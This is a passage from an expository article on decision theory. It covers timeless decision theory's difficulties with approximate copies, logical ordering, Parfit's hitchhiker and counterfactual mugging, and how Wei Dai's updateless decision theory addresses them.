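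The same difficulty can arise in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is only a good psychologist. But if the predictor approximates the chooser's reasoning, the graph has an arrow from her node to the forecast, and she can take one box. The prisoner's dilemma is harder because neither player models the other in this way.

Kollin also compares TDT with an odd version of CDT in which an agent regards any perfect physical copy of herself as herself. Such an agent would cooperate with her exact twin, but the cooperation would fail if the twins' rooms were slightly different colours, so nobody would count it as much of a success for CDT. He thinks cooperation by logical surgery is nearly as fragile. He therefore objects to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later paper on functional decision theory, in which an agent cooperates with a twin who runs only "a close approximation" of her algorithm. He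 could find no explanation of why an approximation should be enough.

One commenter replied that Kollin takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously, since people add these nodes to a causal graph as a practical model of what happens when they decide, and different people may reasonably draw them differently. Ruth could then use a single node for herself and Tom, as an engineer might treat two slightly different calculators as the same machine. This seems right but incomplete, because she would need a rule for when two computations are similar enough to share a node. TDT doesn't have one, and if she based the rule on how well one output predicts the other, she would almost be using conditional probability.

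### Drescher's digit of pi

Kollin worries that too little follows from a timeless agent's choice, but Drescher had already found a case in which too much follows. He asked Yudkowsky what it means for another computation to depend on the agent's own. Yudkowsky answered that the other computation depends on hers if supposing different outputs for her computation would let her infer new facts about the other's output. Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) shows how this definition can fail.

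The case is a variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor works out whether the chooser would leave the thousand behind if she saw a million in the large box, and whether a randomly picked, very distant digit of pi is zero. It puts the million in the box if exactly one of these is true. The chooser knows which digit it is but can't compute it, so she gives it a 10% chance of being zero.

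The agent walks in and sees the million, so she knows that either the predictor foresaw her leaving the thousand or the digit of pi is zero, but not both. If she leaves the thousand, the predictor will have foreseen it, so the digit is not zero. If she takes both boxes, the digit must be zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on her choice. Suppose someone has promised her a billion dollars if the digit is zero. TDT tells her to take both boxes to get the billion, as though she could choose a digit of pi.

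To see that this is a mistake, imagine many choosers, each with a different digit and each hoping for a zero:

| What the chooser would do on seeing the million | Chance that she sees it | Chance that the digit is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | 90% | 10% |
| Take both boxes | 10% | 10% |

People who would take both boxes don't get the billion any more often, and most of them lose the million. One participant in the discussion objected that, among people who see the million, those who take both boxes all have a zero and end up richest, and asked why one shouldn't join them. Drescher gave the same answer as for ordinary transparent boxes, that if someone who sees the million were to take both, the million would probably not have been there. Someone who would take both transparent boxes anyway won't be persuaded by that answer, but she still shouldn't think that taking them affects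 pi.

Yudkowsky suggested two repairs. The more ambitious was to work out which mathematical facts make which others true, and to arrange them in one graph, like causes and effects. He preferred the second, which was to separate what the agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what she learns by looking. She knows of the connection between her choice and the digit only because she has seen the box. So the full box should appear in her graph as a physical event, with one arrow from the predictor's simulation of her and another from its calculation of pi. Surgery on her decision then changes the simulation and the contents of the box, but not the digit of pi.

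The second repair also handles a case in which the predictor truthfully tells an agent that she and a certain Agent X will make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma. This may not be a reason to cooperate, because X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the predictor may simply have noticed that she was going to defect as well. Yudkowsky's principle is that her choice controls X's only if she can know that they match without anyone having already computed her choice, for instance by reading two programs and seeing that they must give the same output. Some commenters thought she should cooperate anyway, since she has been assured that the choices will match.

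Drescher doubted that reasoning could be clearly separated from observation. If a mathematician feeds a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover and reads on the screen that it is true, has she learned this by reasoning or by observation? If it counts as observation, TDT will leave out many connections that it needs. He also thought that stating the rule properly would require solving the whole problem of counterfactuals, which is to determine which facts to hold fixed and which to let vary when one supposes something false. If an agent had a method that could do that for mathematical facts, he asked, why not apply it directly to what would happen if she chose each act, so that she no longer needed TDT's causal graph?

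### Which choice is the same choice?

Even exact copies can fail to coordinate if it is unclear what counts as choosing alike. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes two games in which each player picks heads or tails. In the first, both players win if their picks match, so exact copies always win. In the second, both win if their picks differ, so copies who can't randomise lose, as they did with the left and right buttons.

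But the second game becomes the first if one player swaps the names of the two sides. She now calls a penny "heads" when it shows tails, and the players win when they both say the same word. Nothing that matters to either player has changed. Ordinary game theory treats both descriptions the same way, but the advice to choose as one's copy does depends on what the options are called.

A commenter familiar with distributed computing replied that agreeing and breaking a symmetry are different tasks, and that computer scientists have standard methods for the second. Suppose the copies can communicate and each has her own coin. Each tosses it ten times and sends the other the result as a binary number. Whoever has the smaller number picks heads, and the other picks tails. The chance of a tie is 1 in 1,024. The method depends on the coins, because without them perfect copies would send each other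 the same message.

Assuming that similar players will choose alike is safer in the prisoner's dilemma than in the penny games, because we can use the payoffs to match one player's options with the other's. We can't do this in McClennen's game, where Ann can trust Bob or hold back, and Bob can keep faith or exploit her. The claim that Ann and Bob will "choose alike" has no content there until someone adds a rule for matching their options.

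Yudkowsky had recognised this limit in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), where he writes that his theory works only when the other agent's decision is a function of the first agent's choice alone. We know this function in Newcomb's problem because the problem specifies how the predictor behaves, and in the twin dilemma by symmetry.

A player should not cooperate just because she predicts that her opponent will, since defecting against an unconditional cooperator gives her a payoff of 5. She should cooperate only if he will cooperate when she does and defect when she doesn't. He wants the same assurance about her, so his decision depends on how hers depends on his, and so on without end. Symmetry stops this regress for twins. Yudkowsky knew of no general way to stop it for players with different options or for more than two players.

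### Who decides first?

The regress would stop if one player's decision came first. In ordinary games, theorists start from the last move and work backwards, assuming that each player takes earlier moves as given. Timeless agents can't rely on the order of moves in time, because a choice made today may settle what a predictor did yesterday. Participants in the 2009 discussions of TDT therefore looked for a *logical* order of decisions.

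One proposal is that the logical order of the decisions depends on who can simulate whom. If Ruth can simulate Tom and he can't simulate her, Tom decides logically first. He can treat her move as a response to his, while she has to take his as given. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Tom can decide to drive straight on, and Ruth, who works this out, has to swerve. She loses because she is the better reasoner, which is an odd result for a theory of rationality. It also gives each side a reason to rush to commit itself.

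Other participants pointed out that going second is sometimes better, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who can simulate her opponent always wins. Yudkowsky did not accept any fixed logical order. He argued that if both drivers want to decide first, that is a strong reason to think neither will. He had no alternative, and he said the key issue was that his theory was incomplete on this point.

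The problem also arises in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Tom moves first, and Ruth has enough computing power to work out his move. Once she has done so, she is no longer uncertain about his move, so her choice can't be evidence about it, and she defects. If Tom can foresee this, he defects as well, and they get 1 each, whereas Ruth might have got 3 with less computing power.

The hardest item on Yudkowsky's 2009 list came from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents have to divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then propose a new division to the four left out, in which the four get an eighth each and the two get a quarter each. All six gain, so the new division wins. Two of the agents with an eighth can then join the four who now have nothing, and each of those six can take a sixth.

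This can go on for ever. Whatever the division, somebody has a slice, and the other nine can vote to take it and share it among themselves. Economists say that such a game has an "empty core", meaning that there is no division that some group couldn't improve on by its own votes. Three players are enough to produce the cycle:

| Proposal | A gets | B gets | C gets | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
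| Starting division | 50 | 50 | 0 | – |
| C's offer to B | 0 | 55 | 45 | B and C |
| A's offer to C | 50 | 0 | 50 | A and C |
| B's offer to A | 55 | 45 | 0 | A and B |

Commenters offered partial answers. If the players know that somebody will stop the bargaining at an arbitrary moment, an equal split looks reasonable, because each can expect a third on average from the cycle. Another commenter noted that if the players lose something by delaying, standard models of bargaining give an answer, but the split needn't be equal, since more patient players tend to get more.

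Similarity between the players does not help much here. If ten copies voted before learning which slice each would get, each would expect a tenth of the pie from any division and have no reason to prefer one division to another. Once they know their places, they want different things and face Hanson's problem again. TDT lets two copies avoid an outcome that is worse for both, but it doesn't determine how they should divide the gains.

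### Winning on fair problems

TDT's supporters can still say that it wins because Yudkowsky's monograph restricts the claim to "decision-determined" problems, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses and not on how she arrives at the choice. This class includes Newcomb's problem but not the game with the predictor who rewards alphabetical choosers.

The mixed population is harder to classify, because causal and timeless agents disagree about whether the payoff depends only on the choice. A causal agent will say that it does, since every player has the same two options and nobody can see which theory another player follows. A timeless agent will say that it doesn't, because at a *q* of 0.9 defecting brings her 1 and the causal agent 4.6.

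Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, discusses a similar example from the computer engineer Wei Dai. Ninety-nine agents that follow logical decision theory (LDT, an umbrella term for TDT and its successors) and one causal agent all play one another once. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each LDT agent collects 294 and the causal agent collects 495. If the LDT agents defected, they would get 99 each, so by their own standard they are right to cooperate.

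One of Yudkowsky's two points in their defence is that CDT deserves no credit for the result. A single agent placed among them that runs a variant of LDT, and whose decisions aren't correlated with theirs, can also defect and collect 495 while still taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

His other point is that the tournament is unfair, which he illustrates with a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, the predictor bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output in this situation is to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves it there. The causal agent takes it, saying that the predictor is long gone and anyone could have taken the money. The causal agent considers the test fair, but the LDT agent considers it unfair because the same act had very different consequences for the two of them.

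Yudkowsky concedes that this vivid example doesn't save the general claim he had wanted to make, that LDT agents end up rich on every fair problem where causal agents do, and on others besides. The causal agent's idea of a fair problem includes the $20 bill, so Yudkowsky accepts that the claim is technically refuted. He also admits that the tournament, unlike the orphanage, seems a reasonably natural situation.

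*Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), by a contributor writing as drnickbone, applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem. Before the player arrives, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem, and it puts the million in box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. The predictor ignores the actual player when filling the box, and it explains this procedure to everyone who plays.

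| Chooser | Takes | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | Box B only | $1,000,000 |
| Any other agent who takes both boxes | Both | $1,001,000 |
| TDT agent, if TDT had recommended both boxes | Both | $1,000 |

A TDT agent does best by taking only box B, because the simulation runs her computation and box B would be empty if she took both. Everyone else can take both boxes and get the thousand as well as the million, which is there because TDT agents take only box B. The predictor doesn't examine the chooser, and the boxes hold the same amounts for everyone. By any ordinary standard, that makes the problem fairer than Newcomb's, where the contents depend on who is choosing.

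Yudkowsky's defence would be that the payoff does not depend on the choice alone, because taking both boxes leads to $1,000 for a TDT agent and $1,001,000 for anyone else. But it is hard to object only that the predictor singles out TDT, because a causal agent still does better when the predictor is equally likely to simulate either theory. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, and simulates a causal agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. The simulated causal agent takes both boxes, so heads always leaves box B empty. The TDT agent still takes only box B, for an average of $500,000, since taking both would bring her only $1,000. A causal agent takes both and averages $501,000.

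An agent that switched to a slightly different version of TDT, like the odd one out in the tournament, would win the extra thousand, but the advantage wouldn't last, because the predictor could simulate the new version instead. If every version of TDT could tell that it was a different computation from the others, the versions would stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and each agent could rely only on its exact clones.

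*Problematic Problems for TDT* also raises the question of which kind of problem an agent is more likely to meet. This may be a better way to defend TDT than appealing to fairness, because predictors that try to predict whoever they are dealing with seem much more common than ones that simulate a TDT agent and then make offers to strangers. But the argument depends on what the world is like, so it would not show that TDT wins on every problem of a certain kind.

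Perhaps no theory can do that. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to construct a problem case against any decision theory, which could be taken to show that every theory is outperformed by another in some case. One response Skalse considers is to deny that the two agents in such a case face equivalent problems. This would block the argument, but it would also change how we compare theories in familiar cases such as Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer could then say that she and the one-boxer didn't face the same problem either, since the opaque box was full for the one-boxer and empty for her.

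## Agents in worlds that observation has ruled out

The chooser in Newcomb's original problem cannot see into box B, and neither twin can see what the other has done. In other problems, the agent sees how things have turned out before she chooses. An agent who follows TDT takes account of her observations before she compares her options, so she may already have ruled out the world in which her choice would have benefited her. TDT still gives the answer its supporters want when she has seen only the consequences of a forecast, but not when she has seen the result of a coin toss.

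### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops beside her. Both are entirely selfish. The driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive, and nobody can enforce a promise to pay. He is very good at reading faces, and Yudkowsky casts him as Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions.

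A causal agent who reached town would have no reason to pay, because she would already have had her ride. She knows this in the desert, so she is lying when she promises to pay, and the driver sees it and leaves her to die. An agent who follows EDT does no better. She wins in Newcomb's problem because her choice is evidence about what is in box B, but once in town she would already know that the driver had rescued her, so she would learn nothing good by paying and would lose $100.

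A timeless agent pays. Yudkowsky explains why in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), where he spells out how the theory treats known facts. The agent holds fixed the starting state of her computation and whatever else does not depend on its output. But if she already knows some of the *consequences* of that output, she works out afresh what they would have been if the output had been different. The driver's forecast depends on her computation, and her arrival in town depends on the forecast. Both are downstream of her logical node. When she sets the output to "refuse", she therefore calculates that the driver leaves her in the desert, even though she is standing at a cash machine. If we count her life as worth $1,000,000,

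T(pay) = 1,000,000 − 100 = 999,900

T(refuse) = 0

She reaches this answer without having committed to it beforehand. Yudkowsky adds that she would pay even if she had not known about the forecast when the driver made it, provided he can convince her afterwards that it was reasonably accurate and not a blind guess.

It sounds odd for a traveller who is safe in town to reason that refusing to pay would leave her in the desert. She means that a traveller whose computation led to refusal would never have reached the cash machine, not that the driver would take her back.

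### When both boxes are transparent

The same rule covers Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which Drescher's predictor fills box B if it foresees that a chooser who saw the million would leave the thousand behind. The chooser sees $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B. Schwarz notes that under EDT she should take both, because she already knows what they contain. A timeless agent instead works out what the boxes would contain given each choice, since the contents depend on her computation. If she took both, box B would be empty and she would get only $1,000, so she takes just box B.

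When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported leaving the thousand when both boxes are transparent. They were thinking about the advantages of being committed to one box, and few of them were evidential theorists. Schwarz disagrees with them, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he calls the same recommendation from TDT's successor "insane". The chooser can see $1,001,000 and takes only $1,000,000. Her defence is Drescher's argument that people who would take both boxes never see the million.

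Yudkowsky describes a harder version from Drescher's book. The predictor fills box B only if it expects the chooser to leave the thousand whether box B looks full or empty, and it is wrong in 1% of games. Someone who always leaves the thousand finds the million 99% of the time and averages $990,000. Someone who leaves the thousand when box B looks full but takes it when box B looks empty averages $10,990, because the predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty.

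About once in a hundred games, a person who follows the better policy sees an empty box, leaves a visible thousand dollars behind and goes home with nothing. If she is sure of her own policy, she can infer that the predictor has made a mistake, and her choice did not affect whether it did. It is hard to see what she gains by leaving the money.

### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) raises this difficulty with a coin toss instead of a mistake by the predictor. The predictor approaches a woman and truthfully tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails. It had decided beforehand that on tails it would ask her for $100. On heads it would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Paying will have no other effects, and she will never meet the predictor again.

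| | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay on tails | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| She would refuse | $0 | $0 |

The first figure is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100. If the forecast is right with probability *p*, someone who would pay can expect 5,000*p* − 50 before the toss, and someone who would refuse can expect 5,000(1 − *p*). Being willing to pay is better whenever *p* is above 50.5%, so the predictor doesn't have to be very accurate.

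Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome of a random event can occur in a different branch of reality, so the woman might pay to get the $10,000 to a real version of herself in a branch where the coin landed heads. Nesov removes this easy reason for paying by stipulating that the coin lands tails in almost every branch. The person who would have received the money is a counterfactual agent, an instance of the woman in a possible world that her observations have ruled out.

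He also makes precommitment impossible. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused to pay. Even a causal agent would then have handed over the $100, because refusing would have cost more. But she learns the rules and the result at the same moment, so she has no chance to bind herself beforehand. Signing the contract now would only ensure that she loses money. The hitchhiker is better placed because she hears the driver's terms while a binding device could still save her.

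### Where timeless decision theory stops

Yudkowsky thought the agent should pay, but in July 2009 he listed counterfactual mugging among the problems he couldn't solve. In his version, the predictor asks for $1,000 and the lost prize is $1,000,000. By the time it asks, the agent knows she will not get the million. Yudkowsky wanted her to decide as if she did not know how the coin had landed, and to act on that decision even though she does. He had no formal way to make her decision in one state of knowledge depend on the decision she would make in another.

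We can see exactly where the theory stops by drawing the causal graph. The logical node represents the output of her computation when she has heard "tails" and the predictor has asked for $100. One arrow runs from this node to her act and another to the forecast. The coin has an arrow to the payoff, because it determines whether she loses what she hands over or gains what the forecast has earned her. No arrow runs from the logical node to the coin. Let *h* be her probability that the coin landed heads. Then

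T(pay) = 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*)

T(refuse) = 0

Before the toss, *h* is one half and the first line comes to 4,950. But under TDT she conditions on what she has observed, except for the consequences of her own output. The coin is not one of those consequences, so after she sees tails, *h* is zero and paying is worth −100. She still recalculates the forecast when she considers a different output, but after tails the forecast doesn't affect the payoff.

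| Problem | What the agent has observed | Does it depend on her computation? | What TDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She has reached town | Yes | Pay the $100 |
| Transparent boxes | Box B is full | Yes | Leave the thousand |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | No | Keep the $100 |

The last row also differs in who can face the choice. A driver who predicts accurately never takes someone to town who would refuse to pay, but a coin lands tails as often for refusers as for payers. A timeless agent can therefore suppose that she refuses without contradicting anything she has seen.

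She would pay if *h* were above 1/101, so a 1% doubt about the toss would be enough. But she knows that the predictor is honest, so *h* is zero. Caring about the woman who would have won wouldn't make her pay either, because TDT multiplies the value she places on that woman's $10,000 by a probability of zero, however high that value is.

### Would another graph make her pay?

Not everyone accepted that TDT refuses to pay. In the 2010 online discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, someone asked for a simple yes or no, but nobody gave one. One participant answered that TDT was underspecified, and that Nesov thought it could be set up by hand to pay, though others were sceptical. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that CDT and EDT both answer "no", but that TDT's answer seems undefined.

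The argument for paying starts from Yudkowsky's own advice that an agent should choose as if she controlled the output of her computation wherever that output matters. It matters in the heads world, where the predictor consults it before deciding whether to give her $10,000. A graph could include that world as a separate part and count the counterfactual woman's winnings alongside the real woman's loss. The logical node would then have arrows into both parts, and paying would be the better choice.

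The agent would need a reason to give weight to the heads world after learning that it isn't real. She could keep *h* at one half, but that would violate TDT's requirement that she condition on her observations. Or she could add the counterfactual winnings to her utility function, but then the graph would change what she wants. Critics objected that rewriting an agent's goals can make almost any theory agree with almost any other. Even a participant who believed that such a graph was possible agreed that TDT would not produce it on its own.

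A less artificial argument for paying starts from the woman's uncertainty about whether she is real or simulated. Suppose that whenever the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates her hearing "tails" to find out what she would do. When she hears the request, she might then be the simulation. If she thinks this is as likely as not, and cares only about the money that the real woman receives, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, which is $4,950 again. A causal agent could accept this argument too, as she could in Newcomb's problem.

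The argument works only if the predictor forecasts by simulating the woman, but Nesov says only that it can compute what she would have done. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his stipulation that the predictor is absolutely honest, because a simulated woman would be told "tails" when the coin had landed heads.

In another game from these discussions, TDT does take account of a counterfactual agent. The predictor tosses a coin and asks the player for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Players who pay on either result always end up with $9,900, while those who refuse on either result get nothing. If the player reasons the same way after heads as after tails, one logical node determines both her choice and the prediction of what she would have done on the other result, so a TDT agent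 pays.

One participant concluded from this game that it is rational to care about one's counterfactual selves. Another replied that a person can consistently pay in this game and refuse in Nesov's, because paying brings her money only in this one. The reply seems right, and it describes what a timeless agent does. She considers counterfactual agents when predictions about them affect the real world, but she gives no weight to what happens to them.

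### Why a timeless agent would replace TDT

Yudkowsky had criticised CDT for lacking reflective consistency, but the mugging exposes his own theory to the same criticism. Suppose a timeless agent that can rewrite its own program expects to meet Nesov's predictor tomorrow. Today it doesn't know how the coin will land, so *h* is one half. By its own calculation, turning itself into an agent that pays is worth $4,950 and staying as it is is worth nothing, so it rewrites itself. If it expected to play a hundred such games, leaving its program alone would cost it $495,000 on average.

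TDT's supporters cannot easily dismiss the problem as unfair. Nesov's predictor considers only whether the agent would pay, not how it decides, unlike the predictor who rewards alphabetical choosers. The timeless agent also knows in advance that it will do worse on average than agents who pay, which meets one of Yudkowsky's conditions for counting poor results against an agent. In his 2009 post, Yudkowsky wrote that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer.

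A timeless agent that rewrites itself at seven in the morning would have a dividing line, as the causal agent does, but its line depends on what it had learned by seven rather than on what the rewriting can cause. It will want to pay in any later game where it does not yet know how the coin landed, even if somebody tossed the coin the day before. But if it already knows that a certain coin landed tails, a clause telling it to pay in that game can only lose it $100, so it leaves the clause out.

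Drescher had proposed metacircular decision theory, in which an agent considers different sets of facts to ignore and adopts the set that leads to the best outcome. If she applies this test before the toss, she will decide to ignore the result. But if she first applies it after hearing "tails", ignoring the result means losing $100, so she will keep taking it into account. Yudkowsky similarly objected that the test's outcome depends on the theory the agent starts with. Drescher agreed that he had specified the proposal hastily and that it was too simple to be correct. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) instead removed the step in which the agent updates on what she has observed.

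### Is it rational to pay?

A commenter on Nesov's post argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. The predictor apologises and says it would have given you $10,000, but it worked out that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Heads and tails were equally likely before the toss, so you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when the predictor asks.

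Another commenter gave a more familiar example, in which a company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Many people would feel they owed him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will still live next door to Bob, and you want him to do you such favours again. Your chance of winning also didn't depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Once we remove the friendship and any future favours, as Nesov does, it is less obvious that anybody should pay.

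The case for refusing is that the coin has already landed, so paying cannot make the woman more likely to receive $10,000. Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could count as winning. According to the summary on LessWrong, where he posted the problem, the slogan "rationalists should win" might be a reason not to pay.

The argument from riches, which one-boxers use against two-boxers, doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that many payers and many refusers play the game, and that half of each group get heads:

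| | Each player gets on heads | Each player gets on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refusers | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The payers are richer on average, but everyone who actually has to decide whether to pay got tails, and in that group the refusers are richer. With transparent boxes and an accurate predictor, everyone who sees a full box B leaves the thousand, so no one in the same position does better. To say who does better in the mugging, we first have to decide whether someone who gets tails should compare herself with people who got heads, which is what the original disagreement was about.

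A timeless agent who keeps her $100 can say that it would have been rational to become someone who pays, but that it isn't rational to pay. Causal theorists say the same about one-boxing, and TDT's supporters reject that argument. They can reply that the cases differ, because a one-boxer's decision determines how much money she will actually find in box B, while nothing the mugged woman will ever receive depends on her decision. But a causal theorist can describe TDT as making the same sort of exception as CDT. CDT ignores benefits that the act doesn't cause, and TDT counts some of these but still ignores benefits in worlds that the agent knows aren't real.

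Even the value of being a payer depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet. One commenter invented a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who *would have refused* to pay Nesov's. If the agent meets this predictor with probability *r* and Nesov's otherwise, a payer can expect $4,950(1 − *r*) and a refuser $10,000*r*, so being a payer is better only if *r* is below about 33%. Others answered that once Nesov's predictor has appeared and proved honest, the agent has no particular reason to believe in the second one, since she could just as easily imagine a third that rewards payers.

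The wording of the problem also affects people's answers. According to LessWrong's summary, Yudkowsky argued that most people say they would pay if such offers were made regularly in their world. Repetition may be a good reason to pay, but a causal agent can also pay for that reason if paying now makes a gain more likely in the next round. Nesov excluded this by specifying that the offer is made only once.

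Other commenters imagined a case with higher stakes. On heads, the predictor would have given humanity some immense benefit, and on tails it asks you to murder fifteen people. One replied that anyone in this position should conclude that she had gone mad. Another called that a dodge and asked what she should do if she were sane. If the benefit is large enough, the calculation made before the toss favours the murders, although the victims would be real and nobody would receive the benefit. Some commenters accepted that conclusion. Anyone who would pay $100 but would not kill needs a reason beyond that calculation.

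The mugged woman in Nesov's problem was never in the state of knowledge that the calculation assumes. The hitchhiker knew the driver's terms in the desert and could judge there what kind of traveller it was best to be. By the time the woman knew the rules, she also knew that the coin had landed tails, so she had made no earlier judgement that she could now keep to. A theory on which she should pay therefore needs some other reason for her to choose as if she didn't know how the coin had landed.

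## Updateless decision theory: choosing one strategy from shared knowledge

A timeless agent keeps her $100 in the counterfactual mugging because, once she has heard "tails", she gives the heads world a probability of zero. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai proposed a rule under which an agent never makes that change. She uses her observations to identify which decision she is making, but still weighs the possible worlds as she did before she observed anything. People later called the proposal updateless decision theory (UDT), because revising probabilities in response to evidence is usually called "updating".

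### Choosing the output of a program

Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string, X, containing all its memories and sensor data. It must return its decision as a string, Y. To choose Y, it works out what would follow if S, given X, returned one output rather than another.

Some consequences of choosing Y are easy to trace. If another program runs S as a subroutine on input X, that program receives Y, which affects the rest of its run. Other consequences are logical. A program may never run S but may contain a different subroutine that gives the same output as S on all inputs or only on certain ones, or that returns only the first bit of S's output. Choosing Y then also determines part of what that program does. This is how the theory covers a predictor who works out someone's choice without simulating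 her.

Dai brings in the physical world by treating a possible universe as a program with S running somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which universe it lives in, so it has a list of these world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each has an execution history, which is the complete record of how it runs. The agent's utility function u assigns a number to every combination *E* of histories, one for each world program. Given X, the agent chooses the output Y with the highest value of

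W(Y) = Σ P_Y(*E*) · u(*E*)

where P_Y(*E*) is the probability of that combination if S returns Y on input X. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition" subroutine supplies these probabilities, and leaves the design of that subroutine as an open problem. Another open problem is how to translate what someone wants from the physical world into preferences about programs.

If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others, u splits into a utility for each history and a weight for each program. The weights serve as prior probabilities, and the rule doesn't revise them when the agent receives X.

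### The mugging as a program

Dai writes the counterfactual mugging as a short program that runs once for each result of the toss. (He swaps heads and tails, but the labels here are Nesov's.) The agent starts with $100. In the tails run, the program calls S with the input "tails" and deducts $100 if S returns "pay". In the heads run, it calls the predictor's forecast of what S returns on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "pay". If the forecast is accurate, the final balances are:

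| Output of S on "tails" | Heads run | Tails run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,100 | $0 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Each run has a weight of one half, so the agent pays. It knows the coin landed tails, because that is its input. But it still counts the heads run, since the forecast there depends on what S returns on "tails". The agent can leave a world program out of the calculation only if the program never calls S with that input and nothing in it depends on what S would return.

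If the predictor is less accurate, the agent still pays as long as choosing "pay" raises the probability of a "pay" forecast by more than one percentage point at these stakes.

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) explains how updateless reasoning differs from ordinary updating. An updateless agent works with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and it learns only its location in that collection from an observation such as hearing "tails".

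UDT also gives the same answer at every stage of the mugging, as the older theories do not. LessWrong's reference entry *updateless decision theory* considers what happens if the predictor scans the agent for use in a simulation, then tosses the coin, and the agent gets a chance to commit itself at various points:

| When the agent decides | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
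| After the scan, before hearing the result | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After hearing "tails" | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The table assumes that the agent is sure it is not the simulation, and that the evidential agent believes its choice is correlated with the simulated one. TDT would make the choices in the EDT column.

### What an updateless agent does elsewhere

An agent that ignored evidence would do very badly at ordinary tasks, so Dai shows how his rule can reproduce the effect of updating. In his example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn.

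Suppose the first ball was red. Counting each ball separately, the balls could come out in 3,628,800 orders, and half of them begin with red. S is called with the input "red" only in those 1,814,400 orders, so its answer to that input matters only there. The next ball is red in 806,400 of them, or four ninths. The answer that scores best over all the orders is therefore 4/9, the same answer someone who updated would give. The updateless agent doesn't need to discard the orders that begin with white, because its answer to "red" makes no difference to them.

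The two methods give different results when an answer given in one world affects another. In Drescher's harder version of the transparent boxes, the forecast also covers what the chooser would do on seeing an empty box, so always leaving the thousand dollars does better on average. An updateless agent therefore leaves the money even when it sees the empty box. Drescher had also recommended this, and he told Dai and the others that he too had been arguing for using the original probabilities.

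The theories can also differ when there is no strange predictor. In the LessWrong entry's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals a little anyway. A causal agent in Alice's place lets it go, because revenge would now only add to her losses. Game theorists normally exclude plans with such threats by requiring that every step still be worth taking when its time comes. UDT drops this requirement. Suppose Alice loses 10 from the theft and a further 50 if she takes revenge, and that Bob always steals from people who don't take revenge but steals with probability *t* from those who do. A policy of taking revenge then has an expected value of −60*t*, and a policy of letting thefts go has a value of −10, so an updateless Alice carries out her threat if *t* is below one sixth. The reasoning is the same as in the mugging, though this case is less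 attractive.

Yudkowsky noticed another odd result, involving a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, you wake in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a vast number wake in green ones. On waking in a red room, you might reason that the coin must have landed tails, because on heads you would almost certainly have seen green. But if whoever is in the red room is offered a ticket that pays $1 on tails, an updateless agent that cares about its copies' total winnings values it at only 50 cents, because there is exactly one red room whichever way the coin lands.

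Yudkowsky called accepting this "a huge bullet to bite", but thought he might have to, because any agent that expected counterfactual muggings would want to behave as Dai described. He thought Dai might have solved one of the problems on his list. Dai replied that Nesov deserved the credit for both the problem and the no-update solution, and that his own contribution was to understand the idea and restate it more clearly. Nesov did not think the idea was very new. He described it as ordinary expected-utility maximisation applied to a whole strategy instead of to single acts.

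Yudkowsky still preferred Dai's version because its agent chose one output at a time, in whatever situation it was in, rather than a whole strategy. As he understood Nesov, someone had to choose the strategy once, from a privileged position outside the situations where the agent would act.

### Two copies with different numbers

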